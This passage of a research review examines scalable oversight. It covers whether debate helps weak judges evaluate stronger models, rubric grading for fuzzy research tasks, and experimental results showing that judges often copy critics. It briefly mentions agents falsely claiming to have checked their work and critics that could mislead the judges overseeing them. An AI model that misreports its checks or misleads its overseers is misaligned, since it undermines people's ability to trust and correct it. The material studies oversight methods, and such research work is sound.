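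This conclusion depends on developers relying on agents for these judgements. Developers could leave them to people instead, but according to the paper, people would probably get them wrong too, and the judgements would get harder as agents produced more research. Developers could also refuse to deploy a system without decisive evidence. That would avoid the problem, but a company in a race may be unwilling to wait.

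### Leike and Pfau on crisp and fuzzy research

Bowkis and colleagues take the division between crisp and fuzzy tasks from a 2024 post by Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria on which experts agree. In January 2026, Leike's *Alignment is not solved* reported that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks the team had labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to improve. If that is right, labeled fuzzy tasks may be poor substitutes for the fuzzy tasks that matter.

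Leike was nevertheless more optimistic about alignment than ever, and doubted that automated alignment research had to wait for a solution to fuzzy tasks. Researchers can already measure progress on scalable oversight by the performance gap recovered, on the behaviour of released models by automated auditing, and on methods of controlling untrusted models by automated attacks. Elsewhere they could write a rubric, optimise against it and refine it until it became hard to exploit. If models lacked research taste, developers could train them on examples of it, or let them try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. In Leike's experience, alignment researchers spend only a small part of their time on decisions that depend on taste. The first automated researcher would also only need to be as good as its human colleagues, who could still read and understand its work.

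Researchers usually need an answer key to calculate performance gap recovered, so results from areas where they can measure it leave open whether the same method would work on tasks without an answer key.

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, replied to Leike's post with a different objection. Leike's remedies depend on someone finding the fuzzy judgements and checking them, but Pfau argued that these judgements occur throughout every long crisp task. A model that writes a new codebase makes dozens, such as how to structure the code so that people can read it, what to plot, and which patterns to flag. That is too many for anyone to double-check. Human science copes with individual bad judgement because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. A field run by a few closely related models would lose much of that protection. Pfau also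 expected fuzzy judgement to become less reliable as models moved beyond the human work that now anchors it.

Leike agreed that correlated errors were a worry, but expected a period in which people would still evaluate the important results and could correct recurring mistakes by changing the agents' instructions. Leike thought most of the fuzzy judgement calls don't matter very much, but conceded that improving performance on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weak points. Developers could collect training data from alignment researchers for agents at human level. Pfau answered that the greater danger was agents whose research taste became very good but inscrutable. People would then have to either follow it without understanding it or give up much of the agents' productivity.

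Pfau is right that nobody can cleanly separate the fuzzy part of a research project from the rest. Whether this ruins the plan depends on how often one of these small judgements changes a conclusion. In a project with 200 of them, if each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong in a way that changes a conclusion, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. At 0.1 per cent it is about 18 per cent. So the plan could fail even if most of the judgements don't matter. Researchers could estimate the rate by having experts redo a random sample of the judgements in finished projects, then rerunning the analysis to see whether the conclusions change.

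### How results might still carry over

One reply to the sceptics is that fuzzy work has checkable parts. A research paper, for example, contains code, calculations and quotations that somebody can verify. The hypothesis is that checking these parts catches most of the errors that matter. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that could test it, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with agents' help. If most of the missed errors were misinterpretations of sound results, better checking of code and arithmetic would not help much. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so a low detection rate would be more informative than a high one.

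A critic might also break a vague judgement into small claims. This is the main hope behind debate and the reason results on code might be relevant at all. But some of the small claims will be fuzzy too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether a new agent is scheming. They think breaking up a judgement is still useful if people judge each piece more accurately than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often people do.

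Judgments about the pieces also have to be combined into an overall verdict. Debate, in its original form, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, where one false step defeats the conclusion. A safety assessment combines probabilities that may depend on one another, as in the example of the ten studies, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing method handles this well. A sandwiching experiment could separate the difficulty of combining the pieces from that of judging them by asking the non-experts to judge each question first whole and then in pieces. Splitting the question would not have helped if they judged the pieces no better than the whole. If they judged the pieces well but their combined verdict was still wrong, the problem would be in the combining.

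The remaining reply is that skill learned on checkable tasks generalises to fuzzy ones. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, is lukewarm about this. He says that skills nobody can verify must come either from generalisation, "fingers crossed", or from weaker methods such as imitation. Bowkis and colleagues argue that ordinary human feedback explains why models write well better than transfer from checkable tasks does, because people can judge most writing reliably. Their own example of possible transfer is training a model to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, in the hope that it learns to design a better one. The model might instead learn only what those evaluations measure, including their mistakes.

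A model's skill could also generalise to fuzzy tasks even if the oversight method doesn't, so a test would need to measure both. For example, training on code might make a critic better at finding flaws in research, but debate could still fail because the judge can't decide which flaws are serious.

Researchers could test transfer using completed research that agents did not see in training, which Bowkis and colleagues suggest as a source of fuzzy tasks with known solutions. They could train critics and judges on code alone, then show them competing plans for experiments whose results are already known. If debate helped the judges pick the plans that worked, and training on code increased that benefit, the case for transfer would be much stronger. If the critics found more real flaws but the judges' choices did not improve, the sceptics would be right about what code leaves out.

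## The case for rubric grading as the next test

Completed research provides an answer key only for plans that somebody has carried out, but experts can often say in advance what a good plan must contain, so a rubric can be used to grade plans that nobody has tried yet. Elasky and colleagues have proposed testing debate next on rubric-graded work.

### From criteria to a score

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three levels of detail in rubrics. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgement. An analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, such as accuracy and style. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, so the grader decides whether a plan includes a control group, not how good its controls are. Most recent rubrics for language models are atomic or close to it.

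Experts in the field write the criteria for the most careful tests, usually a separate list for each task. It is cheaper to have a language model write them from a good reference answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. The model also labelled each criterion by importance, and the researchers gave each label a fixed weight.

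One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man over four hours when his blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a measure of dissolved ions). The reference answer is to start with about 150, because rapid correction is risky.

| Criterion, shortened | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
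| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids leaving out the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

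A second model, the grader, then marks the answer. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the grader receives one criterion at a time and writes an explanation before answering true or false. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if the answer meets all of them. The grader can also read the whole rubric at once, which takes fewer calls. RAND, an American research institute, included both approaches when it compared five ways of grading with a rubric.

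Gunjal and colleagues combine the marks with a weighted sum:

r(x, ŷ) = Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, ŷ) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here x is the question, ŷ is the answer, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between questions with long and short rubrics.

Suppose an answer applies the formula correctly, uses the patient's figures accurately, and then recommends giving all 780 mEq at once. It meets criteria worth 1.7 out of 5.3 and scores 0.32, nearly a third of the full reward, even though it advises about five times the recommended dose. A weighted sum always lets competent routine work partly offset a dangerous mistake, unless the designers add a rule that certain mistakes fail the whole answer.

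Penalties also need care. The published version of this rubric uses different weights, with −1 for the pitfall and a total of 22 for the other items. The formula divides by the sum of all the weights, which is 21, so an answer that does everything right would score 22/21. One that falls into the pitfall but is otherwise right would score 21/21, which looks like full marks. In training, Gunjal and colleagues prevented this by wording pitfalls positively, so that avoiding the error earns points.

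The paper also shows that an automatic check is a special case of the formula. Take a rubric with one criterion (k = 1) and give it a weight of 1. Let the criterion be whether the answer matches the known correct answer y. The sum then has a single term, and

r(x, ŷ) = 1 · match(y, ŷ) / 1 = match(y, ŷ),

which is the ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The derivation is correct but says nothing about reliability. A program computes the match, whereas in most rubrics a language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

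### The work that rubrics already cover

FrontierScience, a test from OpenAI (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), uses both kinds of grading, with short answers for one set of questions and rubrics for another.

| | Olympiad set | Research set |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions | 100 | 60 |
| Writers | 42 former olympiad medallists and national coaches | 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors |
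| Sample task | Find where a small mass can rest in a rotating system with two larger ones | Explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel compound affects its structure and behaviour |
| Grading | The final number, expression or phrase must match | A 10-point rubric, with 7 as the pass mark |
| GPT-5.2's result | 77 per cent | 25 per cent |

The first sample task has one right answer, and a solver who reaches it by luck earns the same mark as one who understands the physics. The rubric for the nickel task awards one of its ten points for explaining that the traditional synthesis forms all the bridging nitrogens in a single step, which gives chemists little control over them. An answer that mentions limitations of the traditional synthesis without that detail gets half a point. Each research task should take a scientist at least three to five hours. Two independent experts reviewed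 every question and its rubric.

GPT-5.2 was the best model in the original evaluation, but its scores on the two question sets do not show how much harder rubric grading is, because the sets contain different questions. The question writers also discarded or changed questions on which OpenAI's models did well. Wang and colleagues themselves call the rubric design experimental and expect its scores to be noisier.

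HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics to grade medical advice. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction following. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 are general criteria that several physicians agreed on, for behaviour such as sending someone to emergency care.

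Rubrics can also cover the parts of a checkable task that a program misses. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 software tasks with 1,287 criteria, written by engineers at the "staff" level, well above entry level. The requests are deliberately vague, such as "Make this faster", and ten rest on a false premise that the agent should question. The grader, also an agent, reads the record of the attempt, runs the code, and treats test results as one piece of evidence. An attempt can therefore pass its tests and still fail because the agent being graded claimed to have checked something it had not.

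The engineers sort criteria into four levels of severity, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the top two. Those two levels contain 374 criteria, about six per task, and 203 of them are not about whether the code works. An agent with an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting each of six such criteria would pass only 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, of its attempts. The best agent in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2 per cent, which is consistent with meeting most of the individual criteria.

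Some qualities are hard to put into criteria. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open scientific problems, uses rubrics only for the necessary conditions that a scientist sets, and leaves experts to judge scientific merit.

### Training on rubric scores

If oversight methods are to provide rewards, it matters whether a model can learn from rubric scores. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on their medical and science questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini scored them. In the most successful version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the weighted sum. Compared with training on ratings given without a rubric, this version produced relative improvements of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

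A smaller experiment on HealthBench questions helps to explain where the gain came from:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score, per cent |
|---|---|
| Rating with no guidance | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

A reference answer or a list of criteria alone raised the score to about 32, and using both raised it to about 36. So a rubric seems to help both by splitting the judgement into parts and by passing on what a better-informed person knows.

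The HealthBench results are weaker evidence than they look, because HealthBench is also a rubric test and GPT-4o mini graded the models both in training and on HealthBench. A model that had learned to write answers this grader scores highly would do well on both. Such learning can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, where answers are either right or wrong, but that gain was much smaller.

The weights mattered little. The trained model scored 37.2 per cent with the full rubrics and 38.8 without the importance labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9. Including enough criteria seems to have mattered more than weighting them precisely. Removing the pitfalls from the rubrics made no difference, perhaps because the model that wrote them was bad at predicting which mistakes would occur.

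Gunjal and colleagues gave graders of different sizes pairs of medical answers, one approved by a practitioner and the other an altered version. Rubrics made graders of every size better at picking the approved answer, and helped the smallest most. A grader with a rubric may therefore judge better than an equally capable model without one. If so, it could serve as the reference grader in an oversight test without being a more capable model.

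Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, rely on this effect to train a model to plan research. One model read published papers and extracted a research goal and 15 criteria for a good plan from each, and a second model cut the criteria to 10. The model in training received only the goal. A frozen copy of it graded the plans using the criteria, and it counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfied seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. In early runs, the plans kept getting longer because a longer plan is more likely to touch on every criterion, so Goel and colleagues imposed a strict length limit.

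Machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after training and preferred the later plans for 70 per cent of the goals. They also approved 84 per cent of the extracted rubrics. The preference result is more impressive because it doesn't depend on the rubrics that supplied the reward.

### The proposal

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues called rubric grading "the natural next testbed" for debate. Their immediate reason came from pilot debates on mathematics, in which a correct final answer did not guarantee sound reasoning. A rubric can also assign marks to the steps, as marking schemes for proofs do.

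In the post that accompanied the paper, Elasky and colleagues also describe each rubric item as a local claim that somebody can in principle check. Critics had helped most on code and puzzles, by giving the judge claims of that kind. This only partly supports the test, because the judge being tested would not see the rubric. Splitting the answer key into small items makes the grader's work easier, but the critic still has to find the small claims without the rubric.

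A better argument comes from the sceptics' complaint that code does not test whether a judge can decide how much a true objection should count. A rubric's weights record an expert opinion on this. If a plan loses three points for one flaw and one for another, experimenters can see whether the judge treats the first as more serious. The weights would need to be better than those in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which were assigned by a model and made no clear difference to training. Experts would probably have to set the weights and agree on them.

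As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares a weak judge's verdicts with a hidden rubric, first without a critic and then with one. In their June update, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems but still graded them by the final answer, and listed fuzzier tasks as a next step. *MADRAG* (2026) uses similar roles, with one model arguing for an essay's strengths, another arguing for its weaknesses, and a judge scoring it. But the debaters are told which rubric trait to argue about, and the judge receives a sample essay for every possible score. Goel and colleagues hide the rubric from the model that writes the plans, but they have no critic and no judge that works without the rubric.

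### An invented test

The plan, rubric and results in this example are invented. An education ministry wants to know whether a homework app improves pupils' mathematics. A strong model, the proposer, suggests a one-year trial. Twenty schools that volunteer will use the app, and twenty that do not will carry on as before. Experts have written a rubric for the task, but neither the proposer nor the judge sees it.

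| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns schools to the app or to ordinary homework at random | 3 | No |
| Measures progress with a test that the app's makers did not write | 3 | Yes |
| Includes enough schools to detect a worthwhile improvement | 2 | Yes |
| Says how to count pupils who change schools | 1 | Yes |
| Names the main outcome before collecting data | 1 | No |

A reference grader that has the rubric gives the plan 6 out of 10. The pass mark is 7, so the answer key lists the plan as inadequate.

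The judge, a weaker model, first reads the ministry's request and the plan without a critique. It counts the independent test and the number of schools in the plan's favour and approves it, which is a false positive. In the second condition, a critic points out that schools which volunteer may have keener teachers, so their pupils might have improved without the app. The judge rereads the plan, finds nothing that would distinguish the app's effect from the teachers', and rejects the plan, in agreement with the key.

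One plan is too little evidence, so the experimenters repeat this with 100 plans, 40 of which reach the pass mark. They also try a second critic, which lists every small flaw it can find.

| Condition | Adequate plans approved | Inadequate plans approved | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 36 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 0.40 |
| With a critic that raises serious flaws | 34 of 40 | 15 of 60 | 0.60 |
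| With a critic that lists every small flaw | 20 of 40 | 10 of 60 | 0.33 |

The nitpicking critic produces the fewest false positives, but the judge does worse with it than with no critic. Tests on code would probably miss this problem. A full experiment would also include consultancy, to separate the effect of the critic from the effect of reading more argument.

### Pass marks and rankings

If the ministry's plan had also named its main outcome in advance, it would have scored 7 and passed. The judge's rejection would then count as an error, even though the problem with the volunteers would be the same. The result of the test would depend on a minor point that neither the critic nor the judge had mentioned.

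The experimenters could prevent this by making random assignment compulsory, as *sudo L7* does with its most severe criteria. Or they could drop the pass mark and ask the judge which of two plans is better. A rival plan that assigns schools at random but doesn't account for pupils who move would score 9, so the judge should prefer it whether the volunteer plan scores 6 or 7. The experimenters should leave out pairs whose scores differ by a single point, since a small marking error could reverse their ranking.

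Rankings also fit the way these models learn. Both Gunjal's and Goel's teams used GRPO, a training algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. If a judge scores every plan for a question 0.2 too high, the comparison doesn't change. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the best plan is good enough, which someone deciding whether to run a trial or deploy a system needs to know. Rankings are therefore better for testing a training reward, and a pass mark with compulsory criteria is better for testing approval decisions.

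### Verdicts and reasons

Asking the judge about each criterion would make the test much too easy. Even a weak model can probably tell, if asked, whether a plan assigns schools at random. The hard part is knowing that random assignment matters here, and how much.

Asking only for an overall verdict has the opposite weakness. The judge might reject the volunteer plan for a reason that is wrong according to the rubric, such as that forty schools are too few, and still get credit for the right verdict. This is the same problem that led Elasky and colleagues to move away from final answers. It would be better to ask the judge for an overall verdict and the main reasons for it, then have the reference grader match those reasons to the criteria.

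The experimenters could then see why a bad plan got through. The critic might never have mentioned that the schools had volunteered, or the judge might not have believed it. The judge might also have accepted the point but considered it unimportant, which is the failure the sceptics expect. Better critics would help with the first cause but probably do little about the last.

Results should be reported separately for criteria that the task states and criteria that it leaves out. In a sample rubric from Goel and colleagues, about half of the criteria repeat requirements in the research goal, such as that the system must be fully automated. A judge can check these by comparing the plan with the goal. The other half cover things that a good researcher would think of unprompted, and a critic can help more with those. If the two kinds were scored together, the easy criteria could hide what the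 critic adds.

### What the critic may see

If the critic has the rubric, it can tell the judge which criteria the plan fails. This would show how well the judge weighs true objections, but it would be a poor imitation of real oversight, because anyone who had a good rubric for a real task could give it to the grader and skip the debate.

The main condition should use a critic that sees only the request and the plan, since that is the realistic situation. It would still be worth running a second condition in which the critic also sees the rubric. If the judge does well with this informed critic and badly with the uninformed one, the uninformed critic is failing to find the flaws. If the judge does badly with both, better critics won't be enough. Experimenters could also give the critic the research paper the rubric came from, but this would bring back the hidden-passage design of the early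 debate experiments.

A critic without the rubric will sometimes find a real flaw that the experts missed. In the homework trial, for example, pupils at the comparison schools might download the app at home. If the judge rejects a 9-point plan for that reason, the verdict counts as wrong even though it may be right. A similar problem arose with the programming dataset BigCodeBench. Elasky and colleagues used debate transcripts to look for faulty questions, and an automated review flagged 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Experts could review new objections and add the good ones to the rubric. They would then have to regrade every plan and compare the verdicts from all conditions with the new scores. They should also look for missing criteria in plans that no critic had examined, since a rubric corrected only from debates would tend to favour debate.

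## What checkable tasks have shown about a weak judge's verdicts

Nobody has yet run that experiment with a rubric, so the direct evidence on whether a critic helps a weak judge comes from tasks a program can grade. Much of the recent evidence comes from one small team, whose first results, in February 2026, were mostly negative.

### February: the judge did as well without the arguments

Elasky and Nakasako tested debate on programming tasks and on the first ARC-AGI puzzles. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. In one format, one model proposed an answer and another criticised it. In the other, two models each proposed an answer and argued about both, and the judge could approve both, one or neither. The debaters either gave the first speech they wrote or picked the best of four. Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy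 in all 16 combinations of dataset, model pair, format and speech selection. Debate's verdicts were less accurate in 11, tied in four and more accurate in one.

In nearly every condition, a judge that saw only the proposed answers did as well as the judges that heard arguments, or better. The judge benefited from seeing a strong model's answer, with no measurable further gain from hearing models argue about it.

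Debate did worst when two proposers argued about code. The judge, GPT-5-nano, approved 30 per cent of wrong answers when it saw no arguments, 39 per cent after consultancy and 90 per cent after debate. When both proposers were wrong, its verdicts were right 62 per cent of the time after consultancy and 11 per cent after debate. Elasky and Nakasako attribute this to the judge seeing two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluding that one of them must be right. Compared with judging the answers alone, debate changed 21 per cent of the verdicts, 76 per cent of them for the worse, for a net loss of about 11 correct verdicts per hundred.

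The team later attributed the 90 per cent figure to faults remaining in the repaired version of BigCodeBench. Those faults can't fully explain it, because the judge did as well with the answers alone on the puzzles too.

Debate beat consultancy only on the puzzles, with one proposer and speeches chosen as the best of four. This selection raised debate's accuracy from 72.6 to 80.1 per cent, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers, while consultancy's fell from 78.0 to 75.0 per cent. This suggested that debate might work with better debaters.

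### May: gains for three pairs out of five

For the May experiments, the team used stronger models and the harder datasets described earlier, CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2. It also dropped the format with two proposers, because debaters have no reason to engage with each other when the judge scores each only on its own answer. In the new format, one model proposed an answer, and a copy of the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed and explained why. Both then wrote rebuttals, and the weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. With few exceptions, the judge saw the same answer in every condition, so differences in its score reflect what else it read.

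Debate beat consultancy by 0.14 to 0.16 in macro-F1 for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. The experiment was large enough to make a gain of more than about 0.03 to 0.05 unlikely for those two.

In one of the successes, the critic pointed out an error that the judge had missed on its own. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, because the root's subtree has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has at least 1. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n. Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B reran the examples in the problem statement, added one trivial case and approved the program. After the critic gave the true minimum, the judge worked it out again, tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

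In one of the failures, gpt-oss-120B's program was right for every input except n = 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic named that input. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for n = 0. There was no such rule, but the judge approved the program with 99 per cent confidence.

Judges generally approved fewer wrong answers under debate than under consultancy. As a share of all verdicts, these wrongful approvals fell from 16.0 to 8.7 per cent for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3 to 8.3 for Gemini and from 27.7 to 18.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. Rejections of correct answers changed by less than three percentage points. When Opus judged from the answer alone, it wrongly rejected correct answers in 21.0 per cent of its verdicts. Debate cut that to 0.8 per cent but raised wrongful approvals slightly, from 16.0 to 18.5. Debate therefore doesn't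 always make a judge stricter, since most of its benefit to Opus over judging alone came from accepting the proposer's answer more often.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In this table, the critic's score is calculated from the published counts of its right and wrong verdicts. "Checks" is the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge did its own working.

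| Proposer and judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, answer only | Checks, consultancy | Checks, debate | Gain over consultancy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 0.86 | 0.66 | 99% | 98% | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 0.90 | 0.72 | 88% | 91% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% | 16 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% | 1 |
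| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 67% | 53% | 0 |

Every proposer here was better at checking answers than at finding them, as a common argument for debate assumes. They solved 60 to 74 per cent of the tasks but judged 76 to 91 per cent of answers correctly. This wasn't enough, because a critic has to check answers better than the judge does, and a model can check better than it solves without meeting that standard. As a critic, gpt-oss-120B missed about 53 per cent of the wrong answers, while the much smaller gpt-oss-20B, reading the answers alone, missed about 40 per cent.

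One possible reason is the shared errors described earlier, since the critic was a copy of the proposer. The judges also came from the same model families as the critics. One reader pointed out that this might help, because related models may understand each other's arguments better. The team expected shared errors to matter more and planned to test pairs from different families.

The checking rates are less reliable than the scores, because each comes from only 51 to 89 verdicts and no person confirmed the labels, which Claude Opus produced by filling in a questionnaire about each verdict. But a fall from 82 to 31 per cent is far too large for sampling error, and Claude Opus being equally lenient throughout wouldn't explain it. When the judge saw only the critic's opening statement, the rates were lower still, at 16 per cent for gpt-oss-20B and 25 per cent for Qwen3-4B.

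In all five pairs, the two conditions either both hold or both fail, so the results can't show whether debate needs both. A judge that checked nothing would still improve if it copied a critic better than itself.

In their June update, Elasky and colleagues concede that the judge may have largely copied the critic, describing its behaviour as "likely just rubber stamping". As judge, Qwen3.5-35B had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. This is hard to reconcile with a checking rate of 98 per cent, unless the judge often writes out a check and still reaches the critic's conclusion. The fall in recall doesn't prove copying, though, because critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, which the judge would also find hard. A cleaner test would take questions the critic got right, replace its critique with a false one, and count how many verdicts change.

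A judge can get better labels by copying an honest critic, but copying is much less reassuring as oversight because the critic is another instance of the model the judge is supposed to supervise. If the critic started to mislead, a judge that copied it would offer no protection.

Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone uses debate on a new kind of task. Developers would label a small sample of answers, test whether the critic is more accurate than the judge on it, and read some debates to see whether the judge checks anything. This is good advice for code, but on a fuzzy task someone has to supply the labels, so the audit also needs a small answer key. Expert-written rubrics might be affordable at that scale even if they were too expensive for training.

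### One critique was enough

For the three pairs that gained from debate, removing the rebuttals left the judge's verdict unchanged on 94 to 99 per cent of tasks. For the weakest pair, rebuttals changed 132 of 988 verdicts, mostly from rejection to approval, without improving the score. On code, a full debate between the larger Qwen models cost about 5.9 cents a task, against 2.1 cents for a single critique and a verdict, not counting the original answer.

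Giving the judge more to read doesn't explain the gains. When two independent consultants each defended their own answer, the larger Qwen judge's score rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.694 to 0.638. This suggests that a second advocate is much less useful to the judge than someone who looks for mistakes.

The team does not conclude that rebuttals are useless in training, where debaters might learn to use them better. These debates were also free-form, with no rule requiring the models to break a claim into steps. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of that format. A stricter protocol might make later rounds more useful, for instance by requiring the proposer to answer the step the critic disputes.

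### How much of the gain came from a weak baseline

The team then reran the verdicts on code with a stronger judge, a simpler prompt, or both. The simpler prompt left out the original's instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
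| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

Debate scores barely change, while consultancy scores rise closer to them. About half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the smaller judge reject too many correct answers when it heard only one side, so 7.3 points is the better estimate of the gain for this pair. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the remaining 1.9-point gain could be chance (p = 0.121).

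The smaller gain with a stronger judge isn't bad news in itself, because the condition about the critic's ability predicts it and scalable oversight is meant for judges much weaker than the models they supervise. The effect of the prompt is more troubling, because a comparison between two oversight methods can depend on instructions nobody meant to test. Researchers can't just use the simpler prompt everywhere, because it lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores by 2 to 7 points in all four conditions. This was partly because the judge more often returned a verdict that the program couldn't read.

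### Mathematics, and the choice of baseline

With the mathematics problems added in June, there are macro-F1 scores for eight combinations of task and models:

| Task | Proposer and judge | Debate | Critic's opening only | Consultancy | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
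| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

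Elasky and colleagues report that debate helped in five of the eight cases and made no difference in "the other two", but the table has three other cases: both of the weaker pairs on code, and the smallest Qwen pair on mathematics.

The count of five depends on comparing debate with consultancy. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate beats consultancy by 0.746 to 0.682, but a judge that sees only the answer scores 0.750, so the critic only undid the harm done by the consultant's speeches. For the smallest Qwen pair, debate scores 3.4 points above consultancy but 5 points below answer-only judging. The larger Qwen pair's gain on mathematics is 15.5 points over consultancy but 4.9 over answer-only judging. Debate beats answer-only judging by more than a point in four cases, and by a wide margin in only three. The post gives no confidence intervals for this comparison on mathematics, so the smaller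 differences may be noise.

All three judges scored 7 to 11 points lower on mathematics after consultancy than with the answer alone. The team read the transcripts and concluded that the consultant's speeches often led the judge to agree with wrong answers. Consultancy did less harm on the puzzles and on code, and sometimes helped.

The right baseline depends on the question. For a developer deciding whether to add a critic, the right comparison is answer-only judging, which is closest to how developers already use a language model as a judge. Consultancy is the better control for testing whether a critic helps more than extra argument from the proposer would. It may also be the more realistic baseline for fuzzy work, because a research plan usually comes with its own justification, and a model in training can learn to make that justification more persuasive. The critics' large gains on the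 puzzles, and for the larger Qwen pair on code, hold against both baselines, but the gpt-oss result on mathematics does not.

### The dispute over the metric

The objection that macro-F1 may favour debate because of a difference in approval rates came from a commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments. In the commenter's example, half of the answers are correct and both judges guess. One approves 50 per cent of the answers and scores 0.5, while the other approves 90 per cent and scores 0.18. The second figure should be about 0.40:

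- F1 on correct answers = 2 × 0.45 / (2 × 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.05) ≈ 0.64
- F1 on incorrect answers = 2 × 0.05 / (2 × 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.05) ≈ 0.17
- macro-F1 = (0.64 + 0.17) / 2 ≈ 0.40

A gap of nearly ten points between two judges who know nothing would still be serious, but the approval rates in the experiments were much closer together. The team calculated that the difference in approval rates explains only about one point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair on code. The same calculation for the puzzles, using the published error counts, gives roughly two points of the 14- and 16-point gains.

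The team also recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, which is unaffected by how often a guessing judge says yes. These are the gains of debate over consultancy, in percentage points, for the five cases where the team found one:

| Task and proposer | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
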